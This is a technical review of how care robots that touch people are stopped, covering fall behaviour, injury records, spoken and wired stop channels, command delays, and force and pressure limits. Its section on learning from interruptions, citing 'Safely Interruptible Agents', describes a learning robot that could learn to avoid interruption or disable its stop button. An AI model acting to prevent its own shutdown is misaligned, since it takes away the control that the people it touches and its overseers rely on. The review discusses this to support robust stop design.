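- Level 1: brakes absorb the energy of its movement.
- Level 2: the robot curls up to take less space, whatever is around it.
- Level 3: it observes its surroundings and moves to a safe state. A sublevel covers robots that keep enough power in their joints to do this after the main supply fails.
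- Level 4: it always operates so that a failure or loss of power will not endanger people nearby, for example by keeping a posture from which it would fall away from them.

Level 4 is the most attractive for a robot near people, but it does not work for a robot that is holding someone. If the robot falls away from the person while gripping them, it may pull them down, and if it lets go first, it may drop them. The group also describes a possible safety zone, with a radius equal to the robot's height, in which the robot would stand almost motionless if a person approached, but a carer robot has to work inside that zone. The group notes that helping an older person out of bed goes beyond the present standard for collaborative robots.

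Learned controllers may improve the odds of a successful stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts whether a robot could reach a safe posture if someone pressed the stop button now. The prediction applies to one fallback controller, so changing that controller could make it wrong. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a choice when the stop command arrives. The robot either tries to stop upright or switches to a controlled fall, because forcing an upright stop during a fast run or sharp turn can be worse than falling. In simulation, the method stopped the robot successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states based on motion-capture recordings outside its training data.

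That leaves about 6,500 failures. A robot in a care home might do better, since it would mostly be standing or walking slowly when someone stopped it. The simulated success rate also can't be compared directly with a performance level, which is based on dangerous failures per hour. Prather and Keller's group argues that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall without any component failing, and that success rates are a better one. There is no agreement yet on what success rate would be acceptable for a robot holding a frail person.

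*SafeFall* (2025) describes a policy trained to minimise damage to the robot when it falls. The policy takes over once a predictor detects that a fall is unavoidable. A movement that protects an expensive sensor could still bring an arm down on a bystander. A care robot would need a policy trained and tested to protect people first.

A simpler solution is to use a robot that doesn't need to balance. Prather and Keller's group separates balancing robots from statically stable ones, which settle into a stable pose when switched off. This is a strong reason to give robots that lift and turn people a wide wheeled base. The arms would still need a safe way to release or lower the person, but the robot would be much less likely to fall on that person.

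### What injury records reveal about stopping

Gait-training robots and exoskeletons have been used in clinics long enough for researchers to review the injuries. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait robots, which move a patient's legs while a harness supports the body. The studies covered 985 people. Eighteen of the studies reported adverse events, at least 169 in total, affecting between 8% and 13% of the participants. More than 96 events involved the skin or other soft tissue, 40 involved muscles, bones or joints, and 21 were physiological, mostly changes in blood pressure.

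The only three severe events were an open skin wound, a tendon injury and a broken shinbone. The patient with the fracture had completed 18 half-hour sessions and complained of knee pain at the start of the next one. The clinicians reported no unusual event that could have caused the break. A force threshold might never have triggered in such a case, so the patient's report of pain was an important reason to stop.

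Bessler and colleagues' table of events does not list a stop, or a failure to stop, as the cause of any injury. Most of the stated causes are cuffs, straps and harnesses. However, 71 of the 169 events (42%) have no stated cause, so stops and failures to stop could have caused anywhere from almost none of the events to about four in ten.

How a robot stops matters even when the robot did not cause the problem. In one study, three patients had eight episodes of severe low blood pressure with symptoms. Halting the legs would leave such a patient upright in the harness when they may need to lie down quickly.

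Wearable exoskeletons have a less complete record. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* covers 87 studies, of which only 36 gave any information about adverse effects. One study reported falls in three patients and attributed one of them, which happened as the patient was standing up, to programming errors. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, an earlier review, also describes a study in which three patients fell. It attributes three falls to programming errors and more than ten to faulty crutches, and an overhead tether caught the patient each time. The two reviews may describe the same trial, but if so, their accounts differ. Neither reports whether the exoskeleton stopped unexpectedly, kept moving or moved at the wrong time.

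Fractures are rarer than skin damage but more serious, and some have happened without a fall. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* reports a randomised trial with 161 participants. Two of the 11 fractures were related to the exoskeleton, and both occurred when the person first stood up and stepped. The researchers suspected that the heel bones had already been broken, so they added foot X-rays to the screening, and no further device-related fractures followed. In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, one participant had fractures in both heels after two familiarisation sessions and one training session. Lifeward, which makes the ReWalk, reports limb fractures in less than 4% of users in its *ReWalk Important Safety Information*. Screening for weak bones and increasing the load gradually would probably prevent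 more of these injuries than a faster stop.

Other adverse events come from wearing any rigid device. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* compared the ABLE exoskeleton with unpowered leg braces, over 100 training sessions with each device. There were 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces, mainly skin damage and pain. Removing motor torque does not stop a strap from rubbing, so the wearer also needs a quick way out of the device.

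*Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a 2026 review of 38 studies, found that most events were mild. They were most common when people first wore a device or after the training became more intense. A controller that adapts online could create the same conditions by increasing its assistance without a therapist deciding to do so.

Regulators' records contain even less information. The FDA's *TPLC* page, which collects reports on a type of product, lists 17 reports for powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025. Fractures are the most common injury. Seven reports identify no problem with the device or its use, and four contain too little information about the problem. None of the problem codes refers to stopping or failing to stop. Two reports mention a "retraction problem", which might mean something failed to move back, but the page does not describe the events.

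The FDA's nine official risks of exoskeletons include malfunctions such as "device stoppage" and unintended movement, according to *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications*. RAPS (2015), a news service for regulatory specialists, also mentioned the risk of users becoming trapped in the device. The FDA ordered ReWalk's manufacturer to monitor falls after the product went on sale, because a fall could seriously injure or kill the user and harm a helper.

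The recalls do not supply the missing evidence. ICIJ's *Recall of ReWalk Personal 6.0*, an entry in a database run by investigative journalists, records a 2017 recall after complaints of injuries to the shinbone and the bone beside it, but does not explain how they happened. RegDataLab's *Z-1553-2021 Class II Terminated* (2021) concerns battery packs that allegedly caught fire while charging. The Atalante X and body-weight support recalls are more relevant because both describe a machine that could lose control of a person it was holding up.

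All these records concern gait robots and wearable devices, so their injury rates do not apply to arms that massage, feed or dress people. Incident forms for every kind of robot should record whether the person asked to stop or a limit triggered the stop, what the robot did next, and how long the force or contact took to end. Without those details, an investigator cannot tell whether the stop caused an injury or a better stop could have prevented it.

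## How does a person's command to stop get past a learned policy?

A command to stop can reach the motors through the learned policy or bypass it. A spoken "stop" usually goes through the policy, because a model has to interpret the words and produce different movements. A button wired to the motor drives bypasses the policy and works whatever the policy outputs. This second route is faster and easier to verify, so every robot that touches people should have it. The person must still be able to operate the device that sends the signal, and the robot needs a procedure for releasing the person's body once the signal arrives.

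### A spoken "stop"

When someone says "stop" while a robot is washing their arm, the word has to pass through several steps, and an error or delay at any of them keeps the sponge moving. The microphone has to pick up the word over the sound of the water. Software transcribes it, and a language model determines whether the person is talking to the robot or to someone else in the room. The model then cancels the task or gives the policy a new instruction. The policy has to respond with commands that end the motion, and the low-level controller has to carry these out in place of any it already holds.

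*HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a delay on a Unitree G1 humanoid. A user had asked the robot to find a person dressed in black and wave to him. As the robot approached, the man said "Stop approaching me!" The planning software, still following the old task, started another 0.3 m forward movement 1.46 seconds after this request, while one model was still processing the sentence. The robot then ended the task. An extra 30 cm is a nuisance across a room, but the same delay could have hurt the man if the robot had already had a hand on his chest.

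In separate trials, the robot halted and recovered a stable stance nine times out of ten, and handled a spoken correction during movement six times out of ten. Chen and colleagues attribute failures across their tests partly to the robot's microphone, which did not always capture speech accurately. Nine successes in only ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to almost 100%.

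### Action chunks and the force that a delay adds

Many learned policies use *action chunking*, which means they output a batch of future movements (a *chunk*) instead of one movement at a time. A large network needs time for each calculation, and the chunk keeps the arm moving smoothly in the meantime.

The humanoid controller in *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) predicts actions in chunks of 16. Operators recorded its training demonstrations at 20 actions per second, so a chunk played back at that rate lasts 0.8 seconds. If a robot finishes each chunk before it takes in anything new, a stop command that arrives just after a chunk starts has no effect for 0.8 seconds, plus the time needed to calculate the next chunk. Some systems calculate the next chunk while the current one plays, so a command that arrives just after that calculation starts may have no effect for most of two chunks.

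While the command waits, a robot that is pressing on someone keeps pressing harder. On a simple linear model, the added force is

ΔF = k·v·t

where k is the stiffness of the tissue, v is the speed of the robot's hand and t is the delay. The table uses a speed of 50 mm/s and a stiffness of 10 N/mm, a round figure for a quantity that varies across the body. The last column adds a compliant arm with a stiffness of 1 N/mm, the same as in the earlier example of an arm pressing on a thigh. The arm and the flesh then act as two springs in series, with a combined stiffness of (1 × 10)/(1 + 10), or about 0.9 N/mm.

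| Delay | Commanded travel | Added force, stiff arm | Added force, compliant arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.5 mm | 5 N | 0.5 N |
| 100 ms | 5 mm | 50 N | 4.5 N |
| 0.8 s (one chunk of 16 actions) | 40 mm | 400 N | 36 N |
| 1 s | 50 mm | 500 N | 45 N |

The largest figures are unrealistic, because flesh does not respond linearly over 5 cm, the person would move, and many arms would reach the limit of their motors. Even so, the model suggests that a pause too short to notice in conversation can add a large force during contact. A compliant arm leaves more time to stop, because it takes about a second to add the force that a stiff arm adds in a tenth of a second.

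A program outside the policy can stop the robot partway through a chunk by discarding the remaining movements when a stop command arrives and rejecting any that the policy sends afterwards. Such a program can be very fast. Wu and colleagues found that the safety filter in their caregiving robot took about 0.15 milliseconds to check a command, a delay that would add less than 0.1 N of force in the stiff-arm example. The language model that writes some of the filter's rules took about two seconds, so they run it only once for each skill.

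### Do vision-language-action models obey?

Deleting the instruction is an unsafe way to cancel a task, as Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They tested six vision-language-action models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, starting from 200 arrangements of the objects. When the instruction was empty, all six models moved the robot in every episode, and five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" kept none of them still.

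Jang and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Each recording starts with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed the task, and some developers delete the moments in which the robot stands still. The training data therefore contains no examples in which the right response is to hold still. The researchers retrained one model three times with such examples. All three versions avoided touching anything when the instruction was meaningless, but only one reliably kept the arm in place.

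Those tests covered whether a robot starts moving. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens once a task is under way, also in simulation. It used models retrained to avoid one task, such as turning on a stove. The original model began the task and the retrained one took over partway through. Some retrained models did not turn on the stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but did so in every episode when they took over partway. With others, the robot left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle it was holding. With one retraining method, the robot completed the forbidden task in only 11.7% of episodes, but dropped an object or had a similar incident in 27.5%.

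Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained a model to hold still and keep the gripper as it was at every stage of the forbidden task. After a takeover, this model completed the task in 1.3% of episodes and dropped nothing. In the two groups of tasks where the researchers tracked a held object, it moved about 3 cm on average. Movement of that size could matter a great deal when the robot is pressing on someone's ribs, though it is minor above a table.

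The experiment included only tasks in which a hand-written command to hold still had already prevented both completion and accidents. For those tasks, a robot with a working stop channel could use the hand-written command instead. A learned response would be more useful where holding still is wrong, as it often is when the robot is touching a body. The researchers leave withdrawal from contact to future work.

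VITA-E is designed to be interrupted. It runs two copies of a model on a humanoid robot, one controlling the current task while the other processes new speech. If someone says "stop", the second copy outputs a halt marker. Ordinary software then breaks off the first copy's stream of actions and sends the robot a halt command. Stopping still depends on a model to interpret the word, but it doesn't depend on the output of the model that is moving the arm.

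To train the system, Liu, Fu and colleagues inserted "Stop!" at random points in recorded tasks. The language model's rate of correct responses to an emergency stop rose from 0% to 100%, and the robot stopped in all 30 physical trials. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten. The average delay before a spoken answer was 2.26 seconds. If a stop took that long, an arm moving at 50 mm/s would travel 11 cm.

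The robot was slightly less reliable when someone asked it to switch tasks, succeeding in 28 of 30 trials. In the two failures, the model replied aloud but the robot did not change what it was doing. This could be dangerous during care, because a person who hears a reply may assume the robot is about to comply.

No one in these four experiments stopped a robot that was pressing on a person. The results support training models to respond to "stop", but they are too weak to justify making a model the only route for a stop command.

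### A channel around the policy

In a conventional emergency stop, current flows through two circuits until someone presses the button, which opens both. A safety controller then stops the motors. A broken wire also opens a circuit, so it stops the robot too. If one contact sticks, the other still works. The chain contains no neural network, so engineers can calculate its reliability.

Cutting power can be dangerous, for example while the robot is lifting someone, so the stop signal should start the task's release procedure and cut power only if that procedure fails.

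A robot can also be designed to move only while it keeps receiving an all-clear message. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a feeding robot with a *watchdog*, a small program that checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If the robot's controllers receive no all-clear message for half a second, the robot stops moving. A crashed program or a loose cable therefore also stops the robot.

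Half a second allows for about 30 missed messages, which prevents needless stops when a few arrive late. In that time, a hand moving at 50 mm/s can travel 25 mm, which is partly why the robot has a separate force limit that stops it at 1 N when it is approaching the face. The stop button plugs into an ordinary laptop. Its signal bypasses the user's app and the learned components, but the button could count as a safety function only if the laptop met the required performance level.

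An earlier version of the system also had a protection that needs no signal. *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a utensil holder with a deliberate weak point. If the force on the utensil gets too high inside the mouth, the holder breaks and leaves only a silicone tip behind, though it has never had to do so in use.

A spoken command can also bypass the policy. A small program that recognises only a few words could send its signal straight to the stop channel, without waiting for a language model. It would sometimes react to a television or to someone saying "don't stop". A false alarm during a meal delays it by a few seconds, so designers can make the detector very sensitive. Choosing the sensitivity is harder for a lift, because a false alarm would interrupt the transfer and start lowering the person.

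### Stop devices for people who cannot press a button

Gordon and colleagues place a stop button near the user's head, where a small movement can click it. Users control the rest of the system through a web app, which works with the equipment they already use for phones and computers, such as a chin joystick, head-activated buttons, voice control or a *sip-and-puff* device, which responds to breath. For people who could not move their heads, an experimenter sat beside the robot with a switch that cut its power.

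Other feeding robots have used speech and gestures. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a study in which 11 older adults controlled an Obi robot through a speech interface based on a large language model. Another system, FEAST, lets users create their own gestures. A personal gesture suits someone with only one or two reliable movements, but the robot has to distinguish it from a spasm or a scratch. An interface that handles commands one after another needs an exception for "stop", or the command won't take effect until the current action finishes.

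Nanavati and colleagues tested their robot outside the laboratory with five people who had motor impairments and with a co-author who has quadriplegia and had helped to design it. Each ate a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The co-author then used the robot at home for five days and fed himself ten meals. The researchers' experience shows several ways in which an accessible control can fail:

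- People who used voice control or a mouth joystick could not operate the app while they were talking or chewing.
- Full-screen pop-ups on one participant's phone often got in the way of the app.
- The stop button, a laptop and a mouth joystick took up so much space near the co-author that he described the robot's motion as "threading a needle".
- Before the trials, the team had listed background noise, a failed network and accidental clicks as likely problems.

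The users used the controls for much more than stopping the robot. Across the six meals outside the home, they resolved 47 problems themselves through the app, and researchers stepped in 24 times. At home, the co-author sometimes let the robot move the fork above the food, then paused it and steered the rest of the way himself. The robot detected his face poorly in some lighting, and he did not want it to approach his eyes on its own. He changed the arm's resting position so that he could bring the fork to his mouth with one button that turned a single joint. He said a robot that kept repeating a failed action would have frustrated him, but with this system "it is within my control".

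People may therefore use a pause button that leads to manual control more often than an emergency stop. The pause button cannot replace the emergency stop, because it is in an app that depends on a phone, a network and a free mouth or hand. The emergency stop should use a different body movement from the one that controls the app, so that chewing or a failed microphone does not disable both.

With a *hold-to-run* control, the robot moves only while the person keeps a switch pressed, and releasing the switch is the stop command. This protects someone who faints or lets go in surprise, but it is less reliable for someone whose hand clenches during a spasm. Factory robots have a three-position switch for this reason. It allows motion only in its middle position, so the robot stops if the operator either releases the switch or squeezes it hard.

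Holding a switch is also tiring. One participant in the feeding study ate 30 bites at a median of 70 seconds each, so the robot was active for about 35 minutes. A better design might require holding the switch only while the fork approaches the mouth. That design would not suit a robot lifting someone unless releasing the switch started a controlled descent.

A caregiver's stop button can cover the moments when the person cannot signal. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) reports a user study in which both the participant and the trial supervisor could use the emergency stop, and the robot stopped itself if the force exceeded 3 N. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), an experimenter with a stop button was always present during the evaluations. A button held by someone else works only while that person is watching,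 so these studies provide little evidence about a person eating alone. One goal of the home trial was for the co-author to eat while his caregiver did other work, and he managed it while she did the laundry. A caregiver in another room could not respond to a problem within a second.

### When the robot learns from being stopped

If a robot keeps learning, each interruption can change its later behaviour. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a warehouse robot earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person has to shut it down and bring it inside. The interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers still want it to fetch boxes. A robot could also learn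 to prevent the interruption, for example by disabling the button.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Many reinforcement learning methods keep an estimate, Q, of the future reward that follows an action. After each action, two common methods update Q towards different targets:

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation and γ is a discount on later rewards. Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the robot takes next. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available, whether or not the robot takes it.

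Suppose that continuing a task is worth 10 and a forced halt is worth 0, with no immediate reward and no discount. If a person interrupts half the time, Sarsa learns a value of 5 for the step before the interruption, while Q-learning learns a value of 10. A robot using Sarsa would choose a different task worth 7, only because of the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, meaning that interruptions do not bias what it learns in the long run. They also showed how to modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible.

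The conditions are hard to meet in a robot that touches people. The proof requires the robot to keep exploring, so early interruptions must sometimes fail to take effect, which is unacceptable for a stop button. The proofs for these two methods also assume a limited set of situations that the robot can visit again and again, whereas most modern controllers are large neural networks that process camera images. The result concerns what a robot learns from being stopped and does not guarantee that the robot will stop.

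A robot that learns from human corrections needs to know why a person stopped it, and the stop itself seldom reveals this. If a person stops a massage because it hurts, the robot should learn to avoid that stroke, and a method that ignored interruptions would discard the most useful evidence in the session. But the feeding team's list of possible disruptions includes several that don't mean the robot moved badly: the user may cough, get pulled into a conversation, no longer want the bite or click the wrong button.

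A robot that adapts online can learn the wrong lesson if it misjudges why a person interrupted it. The feeding robot learns during use which of seven fork movements works best for a food. Suppose that, without interruptions, movement A succeeds in 90% of attempts and movement B in 75%. Because A is slower, users interrupt 20% of its attempts for unrelated reasons. If the software counts each interruption as a failure, A's success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the robot switches to B. The loss would be small for a feeding robot, but the same counting method could lead a massage robot to favour strokes during which the client has trouble reaching the stop button.

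Discarding every interrupted session would again leave the training data with no examples of stopping. A reasonable compromise is to keep the recordings, ask the person, when possible, why they stopped the robot, and have an engineer review the recordings before retraining. The learning process should not be able to change the stop channel.

### Who may restart the robot, and after what check?

A learned policy often has no record that anyone stopped it. Its only inputs may be the current camera images, the joint positions and the instruction. As the stove experiment showed, a model that takes over halfway through a task may finish it. If power returns while the old instruction is still in place, a dressing robot could start pulling the sleeve again at once.

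Software outside the policy therefore has to record that a person stopped the robot. It should discard the old chunk, set the controller's target to the arm's actual position and wait for a deliberate command to start. In factories, resetting the emergency stop only permits a restart, and a separate action starts the machine. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists "waiting positions and unexpected start-up" among the hazards of complex robot systems, and a spoon hovering near someone's face is also in a waiting position. The WAFFLE feeding system moves again by itself when it predicts that the user is ready, which suits a pause for chewing but would be wrong after a deliberate stop.

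The checks before a restart should cover both the machine and the person. The G1 in Chen and colleagues' study resumes walking only after the software has confirmed that its controller is ready. That check does not show whether a person's arm has moved since the camera last detected it or whether the person is in pain. In the in-mouth feeding study, the robot paused after scanning and after detecting the face, and a supervisor had to confirm before it moved towards the participant. In Nanavati and colleagues' system, a user who pauses the robot chooses in the app from several ways to proceed, including manual control. The app can also be set to let the robot continue without waiting for input, and designers should suspend any such setting after a stop.

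Anyone nearby should be able to stop the robot. The man in black had not given the humanoid its task, but the robot still ended the task when he asked. Normally, only the person the robot is touching, or a caregiver in the room who has checked with that person, should be able to let it resume, because a remote operator may not be able to see a trapped finger or hear a quiet objection.

After a stop, the robot should need the person's permission to resume the task, but not to bring them to safety. If someone presses stop partway through being lifted, the robot has to lower them to a stable surface without waiting for a command to restart. It should then stay still until they agree to another attempt.

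## How much force is too much, and where do the numbers come from?

Designers have no agreed limit for force that a robot applies to a person on purpose. They usually borrow limits for accidental contact between factory robots and workers. These limits are far too high for a feeding robot, can be too low for turning someone in bed, and barely account for how long a force lasts.

### The limits for factory robots

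ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), usually known as ISO/TS 15066, lists contact limits for each region of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that ISO moved the values unchanged into Annex M of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The European Union has recognised the new edition as a harmonised standard since 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

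Each body region has a force limit and a pressure limit, and a robot has to stay within both. Pressure is force divided by contact area. A push of 100 N through a tool edge of 0.5 cm² produces 200 N/cm², which is above the limit of 160 N/cm² for the shoulder joint. The same push through a 50 cm² pad produces 2 N/cm². DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) explains that padded robots still need a force limit because a wide, soft push can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over.

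The limits also depend on whether the robot can clamp a body part against something else (*quasi-static contact*) or the body part is free to recoil (*transient contact*). According to Zanella and colleagues, a transient contact lasts at most half a second. The force and pressure limits double for transient contact, except on the head and face, where they stay the same.

| Body region | Force limit, clamped | Pressure limit, clamped | Force limit, brief free impact | Tissue stiffness | Effective mass |
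|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No higher value | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 160–210 N/cm² | 420 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 190–220 N/cm² | 300 N | 30 N/mm | 3 kg |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 440 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg |
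| Lower leg | 130 N | 210–220 N/cm² | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg |

The forces and pressures in the table come from DGUV. The last two columns come from the ISO body model, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The effective mass describes how strongly a body part resists being pushed aside.

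### How researchers measured pain

The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz with 100 healthy adults. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes the method. The researchers fixed a body part in position, pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against it, and increased the load steadily. The participant pressed a button when the pressure began to hurt. The researchers tested 29 points on the body, three times each.

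The published limit for each point is the third quartile of the participants' pain thresholds, so about three in four of them would already have felt some pain at that pressure. Many people would therefore want the robot to stop sooner.

The force limits have a weaker basis. They come from a review of 180 publications, and DGUV describes them as thresholds for injuries below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale. DGUV later reported that nobody had verified the existing limits in experiments with people. The doubling for brief impacts comes from two earlier papers. ISO's sources also include a 1988 report on the body measurements and mass distribution of male military aviators, which may be the source of the effective masses.

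In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), Behrens, Pliske and colleagues set out to replace the unverified values. They tested 112 people at 28 points on the body and collected about 29,000 measurements. To imitate pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a pad into the body at 1 mm per second. To imitate a collision, the researchers swung a weighted pendulum at the participant, slightly faster each time, until the participant said it hurt.

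With a blunt pad, the calculated force limits for impacts averaged 1.8 times those for pinching, ranging from 1.1 to 2.7 times across the body. These results suggest that a factor of two, which DGUV had called sufficiently conservative, is too generous for some body parts. ISO nevertheless kept the old values in its 2025 edition.

Behrens and colleagues also found that men and women had different pain thresholds in some body regions. They calculated their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male. In their model, men have higher thresholds where the sexes differ, so the same method would give lower limits for a care home where most residents are women.

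Participants in the studies behind the robot limits were between 16 and 67 years old, and doctors excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. The studies therefore leave out most of the people who need physical care. Behrens and colleagues cite earlier research in which age had little or no effect on pain thresholds, but an 85-year-old may start to feel pain at the same pressure as a 40-year-old and still have skin that tears more easily.

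The participants could also end the pinching themselves. They held a switch that let the operator apply force, and pressing it all the way made the rod spring back at once. The researchers had trained them to tell pain from discomfort. A care robot that uses the resulting limits may press on someone who has no such switch or cannot use one.

Behrens and colleagues report early evidence that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that causes pain. They suggest that future standards could include higher limits based on injury, because limits based on pain will make factory robots slow. This is reasonable to consider for factories, where contact is rare and the workers are healthy. In care, it would be unwise to apply a margin measured in healthy volunteers to someone who bruises when a carer grips their arm.

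### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot that might hit someone must move slowly enough to keep the force of the impact below the limit. ISO's model treats the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring, which represents the soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues derive the permissible speed.

A robot with effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part with mass m_H, which is at rest. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so this shared speed is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost by that moment is

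E = ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is called the *reduced mass*. The lost energy is now in the compressed tissue. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores

E = F²/(2k)

Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F/√(μk)

Suppose a dressing robot might bump into someone's upper arm. Its moving parts weigh 16 kg and it carries a 1 kg gripper. ISO's rule takes half the moving mass plus the load, so m_R is 9 kg. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi consider this rule conservative, since the true value varies with the robot's posture and direction of movement. The upper arm has an effective mass of 3 kg, so

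μ = (9 × 3)/(9 + 3) = 2.25 kg

The force limit for a brief impact is 300 N and the stiffness is 30,000 N/m. The tissue can therefore absorb 300²/60,000 = 1.5 joules, and the robot may move at up to 1.15 m/s.

If the person's arm is resting against a bed rail, it cannot recoil. The reduced mass then rises to the robot's full 9 kg, and the permissible speed halves to 0.58 m/s. The force that remains after the first half second must also stay below 150 N.

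Whether the body part can move matters even more for a hand, because a hand is light. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives permissible speeds of 0.26 and 0.32 m/s for two common robot arms that hit the back of a hand. Those speeds fit a trapped hand. For a free hand of 0.6 kg, the same formula gives a limit of more than 1.3 m/s.

The stiffness values are also uncertain. *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Liu and Althoff, fits a model to real collisions between a robot and a hand. The fitted stiffness was about 5 N/mm when the hand was free and 30 N/mm when it lay on a table, compared with 75 N/mm in the ISO model. Softer tissue would permit a higher speed, which suggests that the ISO value is cautious. The comparison is not exact, because the fitted model also includes damping, which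 adds force at the moment of contact. The paper cites another group's finding that the ISO model is too inaccurate for estimating collision forces. DGUV's researchers have since measured force-deformation curves at 24 places on the body, which should provide better stiffness values.

For robots that touch people on purpose, the formula has a more basic problem. It includes only the energy of the robot's movement and leaves out anything that keeps pushing after contact. At 5 cm/s, the dressing robot would press on the trapped arm with only 26 N if its motors stopped pushing on contact. If they keep driving it forward, the force keeps rising, as in the earlier example of a delayed stop, so even a slow robot needs a force limit.

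The formula can also perversely set a higher speed limit for contact with a child than with an adult. If the upper arm weighs 1 kg instead of 3 kg and the other values stay the same, the permissible speed rises from 1.15 to 1.83 m/s, because a lighter arm moves out of the way more easily. The higher speed would be safe only if a child's arm could tolerate the same force as an adult's, and the studies behind the limits did not test this.

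### How the limits compare with care

ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots, although ISO suggests its principles may be useful elsewhere. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 does not cover care either. The table compares the industrial limits with forces from experiments on care tasks.

| Task | Force in the experiment | Industrial limit, clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Turning an 80.5 kg person in bed | Average peak of 311 N in one direction, measured under the carer's feet | 210 N, back and shoulders |
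| Pulling a sleeve up an arm | 95% of readings at or below 8 N; the researchers ended trials above 18 N | 150 N, upper arm |
| Bringing food to the mouth | Robots stopped at 1 N near the face in one study and at 3 N in another | 65 N, face |

Kowalski and colleagues obtained the figure for turning by having a carer stand on a force plate while she rolled a person towards her. It only roughly indicates the force on the person's body, because it includes the force needed to move the carer's own weight. If she used both hands equally, each might have applied about 155 N. A robot with one pad would have to apply the whole force through it, and could exceed the 210 N limit by about half.

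Stopping at 210 N could leave the person balanced on their side, even though the pressure might still be very low. Over a 300 cm² pad, 311 N would produce a pressure of about 1 N/cm², less than a hundredth of the limit for the back. For this task, a designer would do better to spread the load widely and base the force limit on trials of the whole turn.

The industrial force limit is much too high to detect problems in dressing. A sleeve that pulls with 100 N has almost certainly caught on something, yet 100 N is well within the industrial limit for the upper arm. Even 120 N, the limit in *Dressing in Motion*, is within it.

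The gap is wider still in feeding. A robot that feeds someone or washes their face has to work around the head, but the only point on the face in the Mainz study was the chewing muscle in the cheek, so the study has no values for the gums, palate or eyes. DGUV tells factory designers to keep robots away from the head where possible, and never to allow contact with the eyes or larynx.

Massage is harder to compare because soft tissue varies so much. A massage tool that presses with 50 N over 20 cm², for example, produces 2.5 N/cm², far below the lower back's pressure limit of 210 N/cm². The robot would reach the force limit of 210 N first, but only by pressing about four times as hard, and the client would probably object long before that.

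A pain threshold is a poor basis for a limit when the person has reduced sensation. Someone with a spinal cord injury may feel nothing while a cuff damages the skin on their leg. A pain test on that leg might give no threshold, although the skin could be more vulnerable than average. For such a person, the robot needs limits based on tissue damage, and a carer has to inspect the skin.

For most care tasks, the force that the task normally needs is a better starting point for a stop threshold than the industrial limits. A dressing robot that usually pulls with less than 8 N could stop at 15 or 20 N, or at a lower force for someone with a painful shoulder. The industrial limits can then serve as the maximum for accidental collisions.

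### Lower limits for repeated and intended contact

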